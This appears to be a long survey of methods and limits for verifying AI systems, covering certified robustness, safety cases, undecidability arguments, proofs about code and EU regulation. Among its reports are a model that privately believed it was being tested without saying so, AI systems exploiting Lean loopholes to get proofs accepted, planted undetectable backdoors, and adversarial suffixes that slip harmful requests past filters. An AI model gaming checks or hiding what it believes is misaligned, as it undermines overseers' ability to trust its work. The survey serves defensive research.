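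One tool for this work translates a model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions helped auditors find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so each finding needs other evidence. The descriptions can direct an investigator to a problem, but they don't supply the exact statements about every input that a proof needs.

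### Flaws that nobody can find efficiently

A dishonest developer can make some flaws practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study a developer who trains a classifier for a client and plants a backdoor, a secret way to change the classification of any input by altering it slightly. They proved that for certain training methods, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. This includes any test based on an efficient interpretability method.

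The theorem assumes that a certain mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern cryptography, has no efficient solution, and that the developer controls the random numbers used in training. The result for testers with full access covers simple networks in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. A companion result applies to any classifier and needs only a standard cryptographic assumption, but it covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs.

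The theorem also limits verification. A backdoored network has an adversarial example near every input, so no sound verifier can certify it at that distance. If an efficient verifier regularly certified honest networks from the same training method, its success or failure would reveal which networks have backdoors, and the theorem rules that out. So for these training methods, no efficient verifier can routinely certify even the honest networks at that distance.

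The client still has several defences. A complete verifier can find the altered inputs if it has exponential time. The client can supply the random numbers and check that the developer used them. The client can also require a different training method that makes certificates easy to obtain, and reject any network without certificates. Randomised smoothing still works, because its theorem holds for every base classifier, including a backdoored one. Each defence relies on a proof or on control over the training, so the client does not need to find the flaw by inspection.

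### Models built to be readable

Another option is to replace the neural network with a model that is easier to understand, such as a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x1 is above 0.3, and reaches a decision at the end of each branch, called a leaf. If each test involves only one input variable, the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. A program can then verify local robustness in L-infinity distance by checking whether the perturbation region overlaps the box of any leaf with a different decision. This check is exact and takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

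Decision trees are harder to train than networks for control tasks, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, first trained a network and then trained a tree to imitate it. Their method, VIPER, gives extra weight to situations where a wrong move would have serious consequences. They extracted one tree that provably never loses a simplified version of Pong and another that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks. The proofs cover only the trees, so the guarantees hold only if people deploy the tree instead of the network.

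The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate a diagonal boundary such as x1 = x2 with a staircase, and the number of steps needed for a given precision can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. On raw pixels, single trees do far worse than neural networks. Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that for data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records, there is often no significant difference in accuracy once people have prepared the data well.

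Readability may also require less of a sacrifice in neural networks than people assumed. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were interpretable. With the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of them were. An interpretable neuron is still much harder to verify than a branch of a decision tree, because its exact value depends on many weighted inputs.

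The Pong example also shows a limit of extraction. The extracted tree receives the position and speed of the ball as numbers. A robot with a camera would need another model, most likely a neural network, to obtain those numbers from pixels, and the proof about the tree assumes that they are correct.

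## Language models and other large AI systems

Most of the networks in the earlier sections take an image or a few measurements as input and return a small number of scores. A language model takes text as input and generates more text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up an embedding for each one, and uses the embeddings to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

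This makes each part of a robustness property harder to state. Specifications for text usually list permitted edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym, instead of setting a distance ε. If each word of a 100-word review has five permitted substitutes, the review has 6^100 versions, a number with 78 digits. The output condition is even harder to state. An image classifier has ten or a thousand possible answers, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, and there is no agreed formula for the acceptable ones.

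### Bounding attention

The calculation inside a language model also differs from that of a ReLU network. In attention, each token gives every token it can see a score s, computed by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …).

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, and the result is the weighted average of other numbers computed from the tokens. A ReLU network becomes linear once a verifier has fixed each ReLU as active or inactive, but attention remains nonlinear because it takes exponentials and multiplies varying quantities together. The verifier has to enclose these curves between straight lines and split their ranges into smaller pieces, and no finite number of splits makes every piece exactly linear.

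Simple bounds also ignore that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1 and a value of 10. Their weighted average is exactly 10 whatever the scores are. But interval bounds treat each weight separately, as a number between 0.12 and 0.88, so they give a result anywhere between 2.4 and 17.6.

The transformers that verifiers can handle are therefore tiny. Ladner and colleagues describe two vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, with two and three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The proposers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies by and adds constants. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the perturbation is one brightness level, 1/255. The proposers left out images that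 a simple method could already verify, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 problems within the limit of 100 seconds each. The language model Qwen3-32B has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these networks.

### Certificates for text

For word substitutions, one can draw a box around the embeddings of each word and its permitted substitutes, then push all the boxes through the network with interval bounds. A 100-word review with six choices per word then needs 100 boxes instead of 6^100 separate runs. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers this way in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. On film reviews, their networks were 75% accurate under attack, compared with 8% for ordinarily trained networks. The accuracy that can be proved is no higher than that 75%, and the proof covers only substitutes on the list, not the rephrasing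 of a whole sentence.

Randomised smoothing works on text if deletion takes the place of Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier deletes each token with probability p, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times to take a vote. Suppose an attacker changes r tokens. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all of them, and the classifier sees the same remainder as before. The attack can therefore shift any class's share of the vote by at most 1 − p^r. If the winning class has a share of q, it keeps its majority as long as

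q − (1 − p^r) > 1/2.

The same bound holds if the attacker inserts or removes tokens. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a malware detector, deleting bytes of program files instead of tokens. They reached a certified accuracy of 91% against up to 128 edited bytes.

This method suits files better than sentences. With p = 0.995 and a vote share of 99%, the formula allows 134 edits, and a file of 100,000 bytes still has about 500 bytes left to classify. A 20-word sentence would usually have no words left. With p = 0.9, the sentence keeps two words on average, but the formula allows only six edits, and only if the classifier can give the same answer 99% of the time from about two random words.

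A third kind of certificate applies to a filter that screens prompts sent to a language model. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past such a filter by adding a string of meaningless tokens. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against additions of up to d tokens at the end. Their method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of those versions is the original request, so the method blocks the prompt whenever the filter catches that request by itself.

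The proof does not depend on how the filter works. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered more than 90% of the harmful prompts tested. The method requires much more computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, because it must then check every combination of deletions. A 100-token prompt with up to five insertions has 79 million versions to check. Checking more versions also makes the filter more likely to block a harmless prompt by mistake. The guarantee does not cover the same request in different words.

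The safeNLP problems in the competition do address rewording, and their proposers suggest that such verified networks could screen inputs for larger systems. But the proofs cover only a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, not the much larger Sentence-BERT model that supplies its inputs. All of these certificates apply to a classifier or a filter, so none of them limits what a language model writes once a prompt has reached it.

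### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about how an AI system affects the world, not only about how it reacts to altered inputs. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are likely to be inadequate when people or other AI systems are trying to defeat the safeguards. An attacker may find an input that the testers missed, and a system that can recognise a test may behave differently afterwards.

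Small systems with all three parts already exist. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, cersyve, with nine control tasks in which the system's state consists of two to six numbers. Each problem combines a controller, the equations of motion and a network that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state obeys the safety constraint and that one step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state obeys the constraint forever, although the proof considers only one step.

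The proof applies to the real system only as far as the equations describe that system accurately. In another benchmark, the world model is a small neural network trained to approximate how a drone with four rotors moves in two dimensions. A verifier can prove that the controller stabilises the modelled drone, but whether a real drone moves the same way has to be measured.

Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that DNA synthesis machines could be designed to operate only with a proof of safety. But proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting its effect on the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data about the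 body's starting state. Google's map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain, fills 1.4 petabytes. The effect of a chatbot's answer is at least as hard to model, since it depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it.

Engineers who use formal methods today make narrower claims. For the Perseverance rover, they checked the design of a computer that helped it land on Mars, but not the landing itself. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. A buyer would also need to know that their machine is the one the proof covers, which someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot check.

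Defenders reply that useful specifications can be much narrower. A synthesis machine can provably avoid making any sequence on a list of known pathogens just by comparing strings, without simulating bodies, though it could still make a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. A world model can also be cautious instead of exact, just as a relaxation encloses a network's true behaviour. The drawback is similar too, because a looser model rules out more actions that are in fact safe.

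Since 2024, the clearest progress has been in software, where the world model is easiest to write because it only has to describe how a computer executes a program. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a thesis supervised by Tegmark, is about "vericoding", in which a language model writes a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a specification. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cites the Signal Shot project as one attempt to verify a major application from end to end. These efforts don't answer the objection about viruses and readers, since critics had already expected AI to help more with writing proofs than with modelling the world.

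### Theorems about all programs

Other arguments conclude that guarantees for general AI are impossible in principle. Most of them use Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. "Never gives a harmful answer" is such a property if harm is defined precisely.

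Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the idea with a program that contradicts its verifier. Suppose a verifier V always decides correctly whether a program behaves acceptably. Someone can then write a program M′ that runs V on M′'s own code, gives a harmful output if V returns "acceptable", and behaves well if V returns "unacceptable". V is wrong either way, so no such verifier exists. The argument assumes that V must handle arbitrary programs, with no limit on their memory or running time.

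Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks which verdicts about a program checkable evidence can support. If the rule is never to perform a forbidden action, running a program long enough exposes any violation, but no system of checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and perform the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. For two other rules, that the output must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer, no system of checkable evidence can prove every violation either.

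The theorem is about the worst case. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on self-referential programs, and concluded that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs and is not typical.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. Part of the argument is that when a system can rewrite its own code, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will still be safe after its next change, even if it is safe today.

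### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Companies add guardrails to language models, which are rules, filters and classifiers that determine which requests the system may fulfil. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extended Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails and concluded that some adversarial prompt will always get past them. A journal published the paper in May 2026. The US standards agency NIST, where Vassilev is a scientist, announced it as a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust.

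The proof first assumes unlimited prompts and computing power. It concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with a harmless preface. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for all but finitely many x.

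Suppose that a checker could prove one of these statements. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x that the statement is about. The program would have to contain the checker and n, but writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it prints x, which contradicts the statement the checker proved. A sound checker can therefore prove no such statement once n is large enough, even though infinitely many of them are true.

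This shows that a checker cannot always establish how long a program must be to print a given prompt. A guardrail instead has to decide whether the prompt breaks the policy, and the proof does not show that this is ever impossible. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", a text search enforces it without error, even though the theorem about program lengths also applies to this policy. A system that refuses every prompt also lets no forbidden prompt through.

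Vassilev gives a second version for models with a limited input length. One of the two cases in its proof is that the statement about x is false. A sound checker should fail to prove a false statement, so this case does not show a weakness. The length limit also makes the set of forbidden prompts finite, so a list of them could in principle enforce the policy exactly, though the list would be impossibly long.

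Experience supports the practical conclusion better than the theorem does. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for attack instructions. The paper also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails continuously and plan for recovery after a successful attack. That advice makes sense even if a perfect guardrail is mathematically possible.

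### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem is about all programs and does not rule out a proof about a particular one, such as the proof in the earlier sections that the small network's margin is at least 0.5 everywhere on the square. The theorem also does not apply to a verifier that may answer "undecided". Given the program M′, such a verifier can decline to give a verdict, and a cautious operator then doesn't run M′. Pérez-Acle states this precisely: a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, not a classification of every program.

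For a fixed network with inputs of limited size, the question is decidable even without such exceptions. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has L bits, a program can run the network on all 2^L inputs and check each output. This also works for a language model that must stop after a set number of tokens, provided that its random choices are part of the input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check. Better methods than enumeration exist, but exact verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks. Pérez-Acle proved that a time limit also makes every rule decidable for programs in general, but that any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs.

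The guarantee may no longer hold when the model runs in a loop. An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly and acts on its answers, and nothing ensures that this process ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

They also suggest designing systems to be easy to prove correct, instead of verifying arbitrary ones after they are built. One design runs every output past a judge, a program that checks whether the output is acceptable, and replaces rejected outputs with a harmless default. The combined system then passes the judge's check by construction, whatever the model computes. The judge is trivial to write if the output must be a number between 0 and 1, but for a chatbot's answers it would have to recognise harm, so the whole difficulty moves into writing the specification.

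Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system is not enough, since a general AI may turn into a different system. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, although intractable in the worst case. A developer could therefore require a new safety proof before each change takes effect. This would block some safe improvements and leave the system less free to change, which is the tradeoff Gumbau Mezquita describes. The theorem doesn't rule out a system that changes only in ways somebody has proved safe.

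### Proofs about ordinary code

Proofs about large networks remain out of reach, but proofs about ordinary programs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a joint project with the company Theorem. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. The joint project turned these tests into theorems. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

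EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 test programs, that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks. The theorems assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

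There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs of up to 64 megabytes, far more than the altered versions of a small image that a network verifier fails to check, so the number of inputs does not explain why networks are hard to verify. As with the sorting routine in the first section, one claim about a single pass through a loop can cover a file of any length, but few claims of this kind can be made about a trained network.

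The specification was also easy to write. "Does not crash" means the same thing for a program that unpacks images as for one that reads fonts, and the existing tests already expressed it. When a property was false, Claude could patch the faulty lines and try again. Nobody knows how to repair a neural network's behaviour with such a local change and be sure that the rest of its behaviour stays the same.

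The same methods could be applied to the program that runs a language model, since that program is ordinary code. A proof might show that the program never reads outside its memory, or even that it performs exactly the arithmetic the model's design prescribes. But either proof would still hold with random numbers in place of the trained weights, so it cannot show anything about what the model learned, including whether the model will help someone build a weapon.

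### Code that a model writes, and code around it

Machine-checked proofs suit programs that a language model writes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense in a proof, because a small trusted checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The user then has to trust only the checker and the specification, as with a verifier's checkable proofs.

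The specification needs careful reading, especially if the model wrote that too. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and this is easy to prove. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* that specifying and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Wayne (2026) similarly points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that some properties people care about cannot be written in TLA+, a language for describing systems.

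The checker also deserves some scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which include some Lean code. It recommends running certain tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, partly because Lean has had a soundness bug and partly because AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes to get a result accepted. In many cases, nobody had yet run the tests systematically.

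Errors can also occur in the unverified software that a verified program runs on. The blog kirancodes.me describes a compression library with a proof in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte returns the original. In more than 105 million test runs, a Claude agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which the library runs on and which is not verified.

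Proofs about the code around a model can guarantee limits on what the model can do. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a program that adds up the day's payments and refuses any that would bring the total above $100. A proof can show that this program never exceeds the limit, whatever requests it receives. The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests, so it doesn't require the model's weights or any understanding of them, and it holds even if the model is hostile or an attacker controls it. The proof does not cover how the agent spends the $100, or whether the agent persuades its owner to raise the limit.

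## Judging a claim that a network has been verified

People who buy, insure or regulate an AI system often see only a claim that someone verified it, not the proof. Suppose a company sells a classifier of small colour photographs as "certified robust", and its data sheet gives a certified accuracy of 66% at an L-infinity ε of 2/255. The figure is realistic, because the CNN-7 network in the section on training reached 66.04% on CIFAR-10. That network's other results show what the claim leaves out.

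Of the 10,000 test images, the network classified 6,604 correctly and the verifier proved those robust. The network misclassified 1,646 without any attack. It classified the remaining 1,750 correctly, but the verifier did not prove them robust. The verifier ran out of time on at most 658 of these, so at least 1,092 have a counterexample within two brightness levels. Most of the 34% that were not proved robust are therefore known failures, which a buyer could mistake for images that nobody has checked yet.

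The table lists questions to ask about such a claim.

| Question | Why the figure does not answer it | Evidence that would |
|---|---|---|
| Which network? | Retraining or compressing a network changes its weights, and the old certificates no longer apply | A digital fingerprint of the weight file that matches in the test report and the product |
| Which inputs? | The test images come from a public collection, and the customer's photographs may be harder | Certified accuracy on a random sample of the customer's own labelled photographs |
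| Which region? | The proof covers two brightness levels per pixel value, but not rotation, blur or a sticker | The specification files, compared with the changes that happen in use |
| Which arithmetic? | The proof may assume exact numbers, while the product rounds | A bound on rounding errors for the product's hardware and number format |
| Which tool? | Verifiers have bugs | The tool's version and its results on problems with known answers, or proofs that a separate checker accepts |
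| What happens to the other 34%? | The figure combines errors, counterexamples and timeouts | A separate count of each, and the product's rule for handling uncertified predictions |
| Is a certified prediction correct? | Certified accuracy depends on labels, which nobody has for a new image | The share of certified predictions that are wrong on labelled images |

### Certificates for new images

New images the product receives have no labels, so the verifier may certify a wrong prediction. The data sheet doesn't give the number of the 1,646 misclassified images that would also get a certificate. The share of certified predictions in the test that are correct could be anywhere from 100%, if none of them would, to 80% of 8,250, if all of them would. The company could find out by running the verifier on the misclassified images.

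The test centres each region on an unaltered photograph, but in use an attacker may already have altered the image at the centre. If the attacker changed the photograph by at most ε and the verifier certifies the altered image at the same ε, the original lies within the certified region. The network therefore gives both images the same class, so the attack did not change the prediction. This holds as long as the attacker stayed within ε.

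An attacker can also prevent certification. Suppose a photograph is 3/255 away from the nearest decision boundary, so it passes the test at 2/255. If an attacker moves it 2/255 towards the boundary, the prediction is still right, but the boundary is now only 1/255 away and the verifier finds a counterexample. Every altered version gets a certificate only if the original is robust at 2ε. The 66% therefore probably overstates how many images would still get a certificate under attack. If the product sends uncertified images to a person, an attacker could overload that person without changing any predictions.

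### The objection to "guaranteed"

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. One of their complaints, which they call detection without distinction, is that a certificate does not distinguish a clean input from one that an attacker has altered.

The small network from the earlier sections shows how this happens. Its margin is m = 2.5 − h1 − h2, and inputs may now lie outside the square. At (1, 0), m is 0.5 and the network predicts class A. An attacker raises x1 to 1.5, which lowers m to −0.5 and changes the prediction to class B. If both inputs then vary by up to 0.2, m stays at or below −0.1, so a verifier certifies class B. The altered input gets a valid certificate because the attack changed x1 by 0.5, which is more than the certified radius of 0.2.

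Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information an operator currently gets from a certification method is the absence of a certificate. This seems too strong, because they accept that a certified prediction stays constant against an attacker known to stay within ε, and a missing certificate may mean only that the verifier ran out of time. Whether an operator can rely on a certificate depends on whether they can know the attacker's limits. Someone who uploads an image can change its pixels by any amount, so a small ε is useful only if a person or another program would notice a larger change.

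A certificate can help an attacker, because its radius shows which changes are too small to be worth trying. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. A company can follow this advice for live inputs and still publish its certificates for test images.

They also complain that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing a certification method. Researchers mostly test on the same few image collections and rarely compare how much computation and memory the methods need. Randomised smoothing can spread its many runs over many processors and needs little memory beyond the model itself, while interval bounds need far fewer runs but can require much more memory. The verification competition compares methods fairly, but it doesn't cover smoothing or Lipschitz methods. Users also need help interpreting a radius, because a distance of 2 from the input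 may include every image in one dataset and none in another.

Their third concern is the word "guaranteed". A company that believes its classifier is guaranteed to be robust may see no need for other safeguards, and an attacker can then use a change that the certificate does not cover. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel can change the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by 255 levels, far more than a limit of two levels.

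Cullen and colleagues answer two possible defenses of certification. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They agree, but expect the label "guaranteed" to make people complacent. The second is that researchers are developing these methods for technical users, and ease of use can come later. They answer that technical users also need to know the limits, and that other people in a company will read the same claims.

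They give no measurements of how often certificates lead companies to drop safeguards, so the complacency is a prediction. The experiments in which explanations made people accept an AI's wrong answers give it some support, but only by analogy. A more precise claim would remove much of the risk with almost no extra effort. The invented company could write: "For 66% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a verifier proved that changing every pixel value by up to two brightness levels cannot alter the correct prediction, assuming exact arithmetic."

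### Why a proved network does not make a safe system

Even a precise claim concerns one output of one network. A controller's output changes the world, and the changed world supplies the next input. To prove that a car keeps its distance, one has to follow this loop:

1. Start from a set of possible states, such as ranges of positions and speeds.
2. Enclose every command that the network could give in those states.
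3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state that those commands could lead to before the network takes its next reading.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, and repeat from step 2 with the new set.

The excess in each enclosure carries over to the next, as it does with bounds on a network's layers. A controller that acts every 0.02 seconds takes 500 steps in ten seconds. If each step adds an unnecessary 1% to the set's width, the set is about 145 times too wide by the end.

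The annual ARCH competition tests tools that carry out this calculation. The latest *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks. In the simplest example, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes, and all four tools proved that it does. The table shows harder cases for the three tools that model a controller taking readings at fixed intervals.

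| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with four rotors, reaching and holding a height | Proved in 33 seconds | Proved in 58 minutes | Undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved in 7 minutes | Proved in 2 minutes | Undecided |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | Proved in 2 seconds | Proved in 22 seconds | Proved in 8 seconds |
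| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Undecided | Proved in 67 seconds | Proved in 14 minutes |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The "more robust" pendulum controller had to keep the pendulum within tighter limits than the other one, so the table does not show that it is worse. But its name does not guarantee that it meets its own requirement.

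A safety proof can depend on what a person is assumed to do, as one benchmark shows. One aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending towards its height. Every second, one of nine networks advises the pilot, who can choose among several permitted accelerations. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. Analysis with CORA and CROWN-Reach showed that, at an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, they do so if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration but not if the pilot always chooses the least helpful one.

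Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other and the advice is always "do not descend". With the middle permitted acceleration, 9.4 feet per second squared, the gap never falls below 102.8 feet, but with the weakest, about 8 feet per second squared, it falls to 97.7 feet. The JuliaReach analysis covered only the middle choice and reported this case as verified. The original requirement is false because it covers every permitted choice, including the weakest.

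Assumptions about timing can also change the verification result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller takes a reading every 0.05 seconds and holds its command between readings. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirement under that assumption. immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously, found a violation with the same network and weights.

The starting set matters as well. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a cart, but only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width, so the proof covers 2.6% of the original set by volume. The results table marks this only with an asterisk, so someone who reads only the table entry could miss it.

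The controllers in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues report almost no change since 2025 except in JuliaReach's speed. Most of the controllers receive the state directly, as numbers. A real car has to estimate the distance ahead from a camera or radar, and if a neural network does this, the system-level proof needs a bound on that network's errors. Robustness around labelled photographs does not provide that bound, because a network can give the same wrong distance for every slightly altered version of an image.

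### What an assessor can check

How many of these questions an outside assessor can answer depends on what the company hands over.

| Access | What the assessor can establish | What the assessor must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Accuracy on chosen images, and any counterexamples that an attack finds | The 66% figure, and that the service will keep running the same network |
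| Weights | Certified accuracy on old and new images, using a verifier of the assessor's choice | The verifier, the training process, and that the product uses these weights |
| Weights, training records and checkable proofs | All of the above without trusting the verifier, and whether test images influenced the training | The accuracy of the records, and that the product uses these weights and the assumed arithmetic |

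An assessor with query access can refute the claim but not confirm it. To refute it, the assessor needs a list of the 6,604 images that the company says are certified. If an attack changes the prediction for one of them within two brightness levels, that image's certificate is false for the deployed program. If the assessor doesn't have the list, the company can reply that the image was among the 34% it did not certify. Randomised smoothing would not help, because it would certify only the assessor's own vote over the network's answers.

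An assessor who has the weights can test the figure on new photographs. If the true rate is 66% and the assessor runs the verification on 500 new images of the same kind, between 309 and 351 should usually be both certified and correctly classified. A much lower count would suggest that the new photographs are harder or that the company adjusted its training to suit the public test images, which is common practice in research. The assessor could use the training records to find out which. Records of the random numbers used in training also matter if a dishonest supplier might have planted an undetectable backdoor.

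Even someone with full access needs to know about the camera, where it will operate and who might attack it to judge whether two brightness levels is a sensible limit.

### What laws and standards require

In the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act, *Article 15* requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for instance through backup systems. The Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires providers to take measures against them "where appropriate". In verification research, however, "robustness" mostly means resistance to adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes this adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data.

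Article 15 sets no ε or minimum certified accuracy, and it does not mention proof. Certifying a classifier on 66% of test images therefore does not by itself determine whether it complies. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists robustness test reports among the evidence of compliance.

*Article 13*, on transparency, requires that an organisation using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. The instructions must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to which the provider has tested the system and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the organisation must explain the role that AI played and the main elements of the decision. A sufficient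 explanation in the mathematical sense could contribute to this, but the right does not require one.

Regulators get more access than customers. Under *Article 74*, market surveillance authorities can obtain the documentation and the training, validation and test data. They can obtain source code only after a reasoned request and under two conditions, including that they need it to assess whether the system complies. These provisions do not mention proofs or the weights a verifier needs.

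The requirements in Articles 13 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

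Aviation has its own rules, which must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply them to individual areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) also lists new draft guidance from June. There, EASA asks for evidence, but not proof, that a system works safely within its declared operating conditions, including robustness testing. It also asks for explanations suited to the situation.

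In a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA nevertheless found that formal methods can help to meet some of its certification objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. EASA's conference paper also says that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if it fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. This position resembles the argument for checkable proofs.

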